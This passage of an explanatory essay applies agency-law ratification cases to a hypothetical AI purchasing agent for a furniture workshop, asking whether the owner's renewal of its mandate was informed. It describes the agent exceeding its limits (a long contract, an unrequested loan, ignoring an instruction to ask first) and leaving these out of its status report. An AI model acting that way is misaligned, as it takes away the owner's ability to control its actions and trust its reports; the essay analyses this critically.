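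The agent's authority to buy materials covered opening the marketplace accounts, and the owner can close any of them at any time. If the owner considers customers' delivery addresses confidential, failing to report that the agent uploaded them is a separate omission that would invalidate any permission to upload more.

The dropped supplier is the hardest omission to classify. Most owners would be satisfied with a stricter rule. But an owner whose father had bought from that firm for forty years might have ended the mandate on learning of its loss. In that case, this omission alone would invalidate the whole renewal.

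Omitting the skipped inspections makes the whole approval uninformed because they undermine the reason for renewing. On the earlier figures, the owner's best choice was to pay for an inspection and wait for the result, so no sensible owner would have renewed on unchanged terms that day. At a firm that bought very little of this grade, the same omission would make the approval uninformed only for the power to buy that grade.

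The import licence doesn't affect the renewal, because the authority's decision doesn't depend on who buys the timber. It is still the most urgent item to correct, because any backup order has to go in before week 3 and the owner found out about it two weeks into the quarter.

The status report omitted that the agent had signed a contract four times as long as its mandate, arranged a loan that nobody had asked for, and ignored an instruction to ask first. Each of these calls for a new limit, but together they suggest that the agent may not keep to new limits. The owner could therefore reasonably end the mandate even if the inspector passes every board.

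If the agent had added one line to the report, "We stopped inspecting one grade of timber in week 5, and its quality is unchecked", an owner who renewed anyway would have accepted that risk. The renewal would then have been valid in part, excluding the powers to borrow, sign long contracts or change suppliers.

### When an omission comes to light

The agent should send a correction as soon as anyone notices the omission, rather than wait for the next quarterly report. The Delaware judges warned that even a fully candid disclosure can come too late to be of use. The correction should state the omitted fact, when it happened, why it was missing and which of the owner's later decisions relied on the incomplete account. The agent, or preferably a separate program, should then search the log for similar omissions, since an agent that left out one loan may have left out another.

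Meanwhile, the owner should pause the powers that the omission affects. At the furniture firm, these are borrowing, signing contracts longer than three months, changing suppliers and buying the uninspected grade. The agent can keep paying for the $15,000 of orders and watching for news of the licence. Stopping everything would leave the workshop without glue and might breach unrelated agreements. The bank and the vendor's control panel should enforce the pause, and the owner has to tell the lender and the suppliers about it.

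The owner can still object after using the timber. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a principal who benefits from an unauthorised purchase hasn't ratified it if they learned the truth only after reselling the goods, when it was too late to return them. Selling tables made from the timber before learning the truth therefore doesn't count as approval. In *Prentiss v. Nelson* (Minnesota, 1897), the court explained that a principal who ratified a deal without knowing the material facts may disavow it on learning them.

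But the owner can't wait indefinitely. According to DeMott, German law lets the other side demand to know whether the principal ratifies, and treats two weeks without an answer as a refusal. American law has no fixed deadline, but an owner who knows the terms and keeps accepting deliveries may approve the contract by conduct. Taking the timber only because leaving would cost $14,000 shouldn't by itself excuse the agent. DeMott notes that American principals who ratify to avoid a loss keep their claims against the agent. If the agent is an AI, any such claim would have to be against the vendor.

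Finally, the owner decides afresh whether to extend, amend or end the mandate, and is free to leave it unchanged. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that knowing, uncoerced assent after full disclosure can clear even conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Trans Union's directors fell short of that standard twice. In October they approved a remedy they hadn't read, and in January they had the facts but could no longer safely refuse. The owner should therefore decide before the agent makes another commitment that is expensive to leave, and should see the cost of ending the mandate now beside the cost of continuing.

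The German default would work well here. If the owner doesn't answer by a set date, the paused powers should lapse. Otherwise an owner who overlooks the correction would restore the agent's borrowing power without deciding to.

An owner who ends the mandate whenever an agent corrects itself will teach vendors to sell agents that don't correct themselves. It would be better to pause the same powers no matter who finds the omission, but count a prompt correction in the agent's favour when deciding whether to keep it. This agent gets no such credit, because the owner learned about the contract from an invoice. If the owner gives it another task, the first should be to book the timber inspector, because the inspection may settle whether the other terms are worth discussing.
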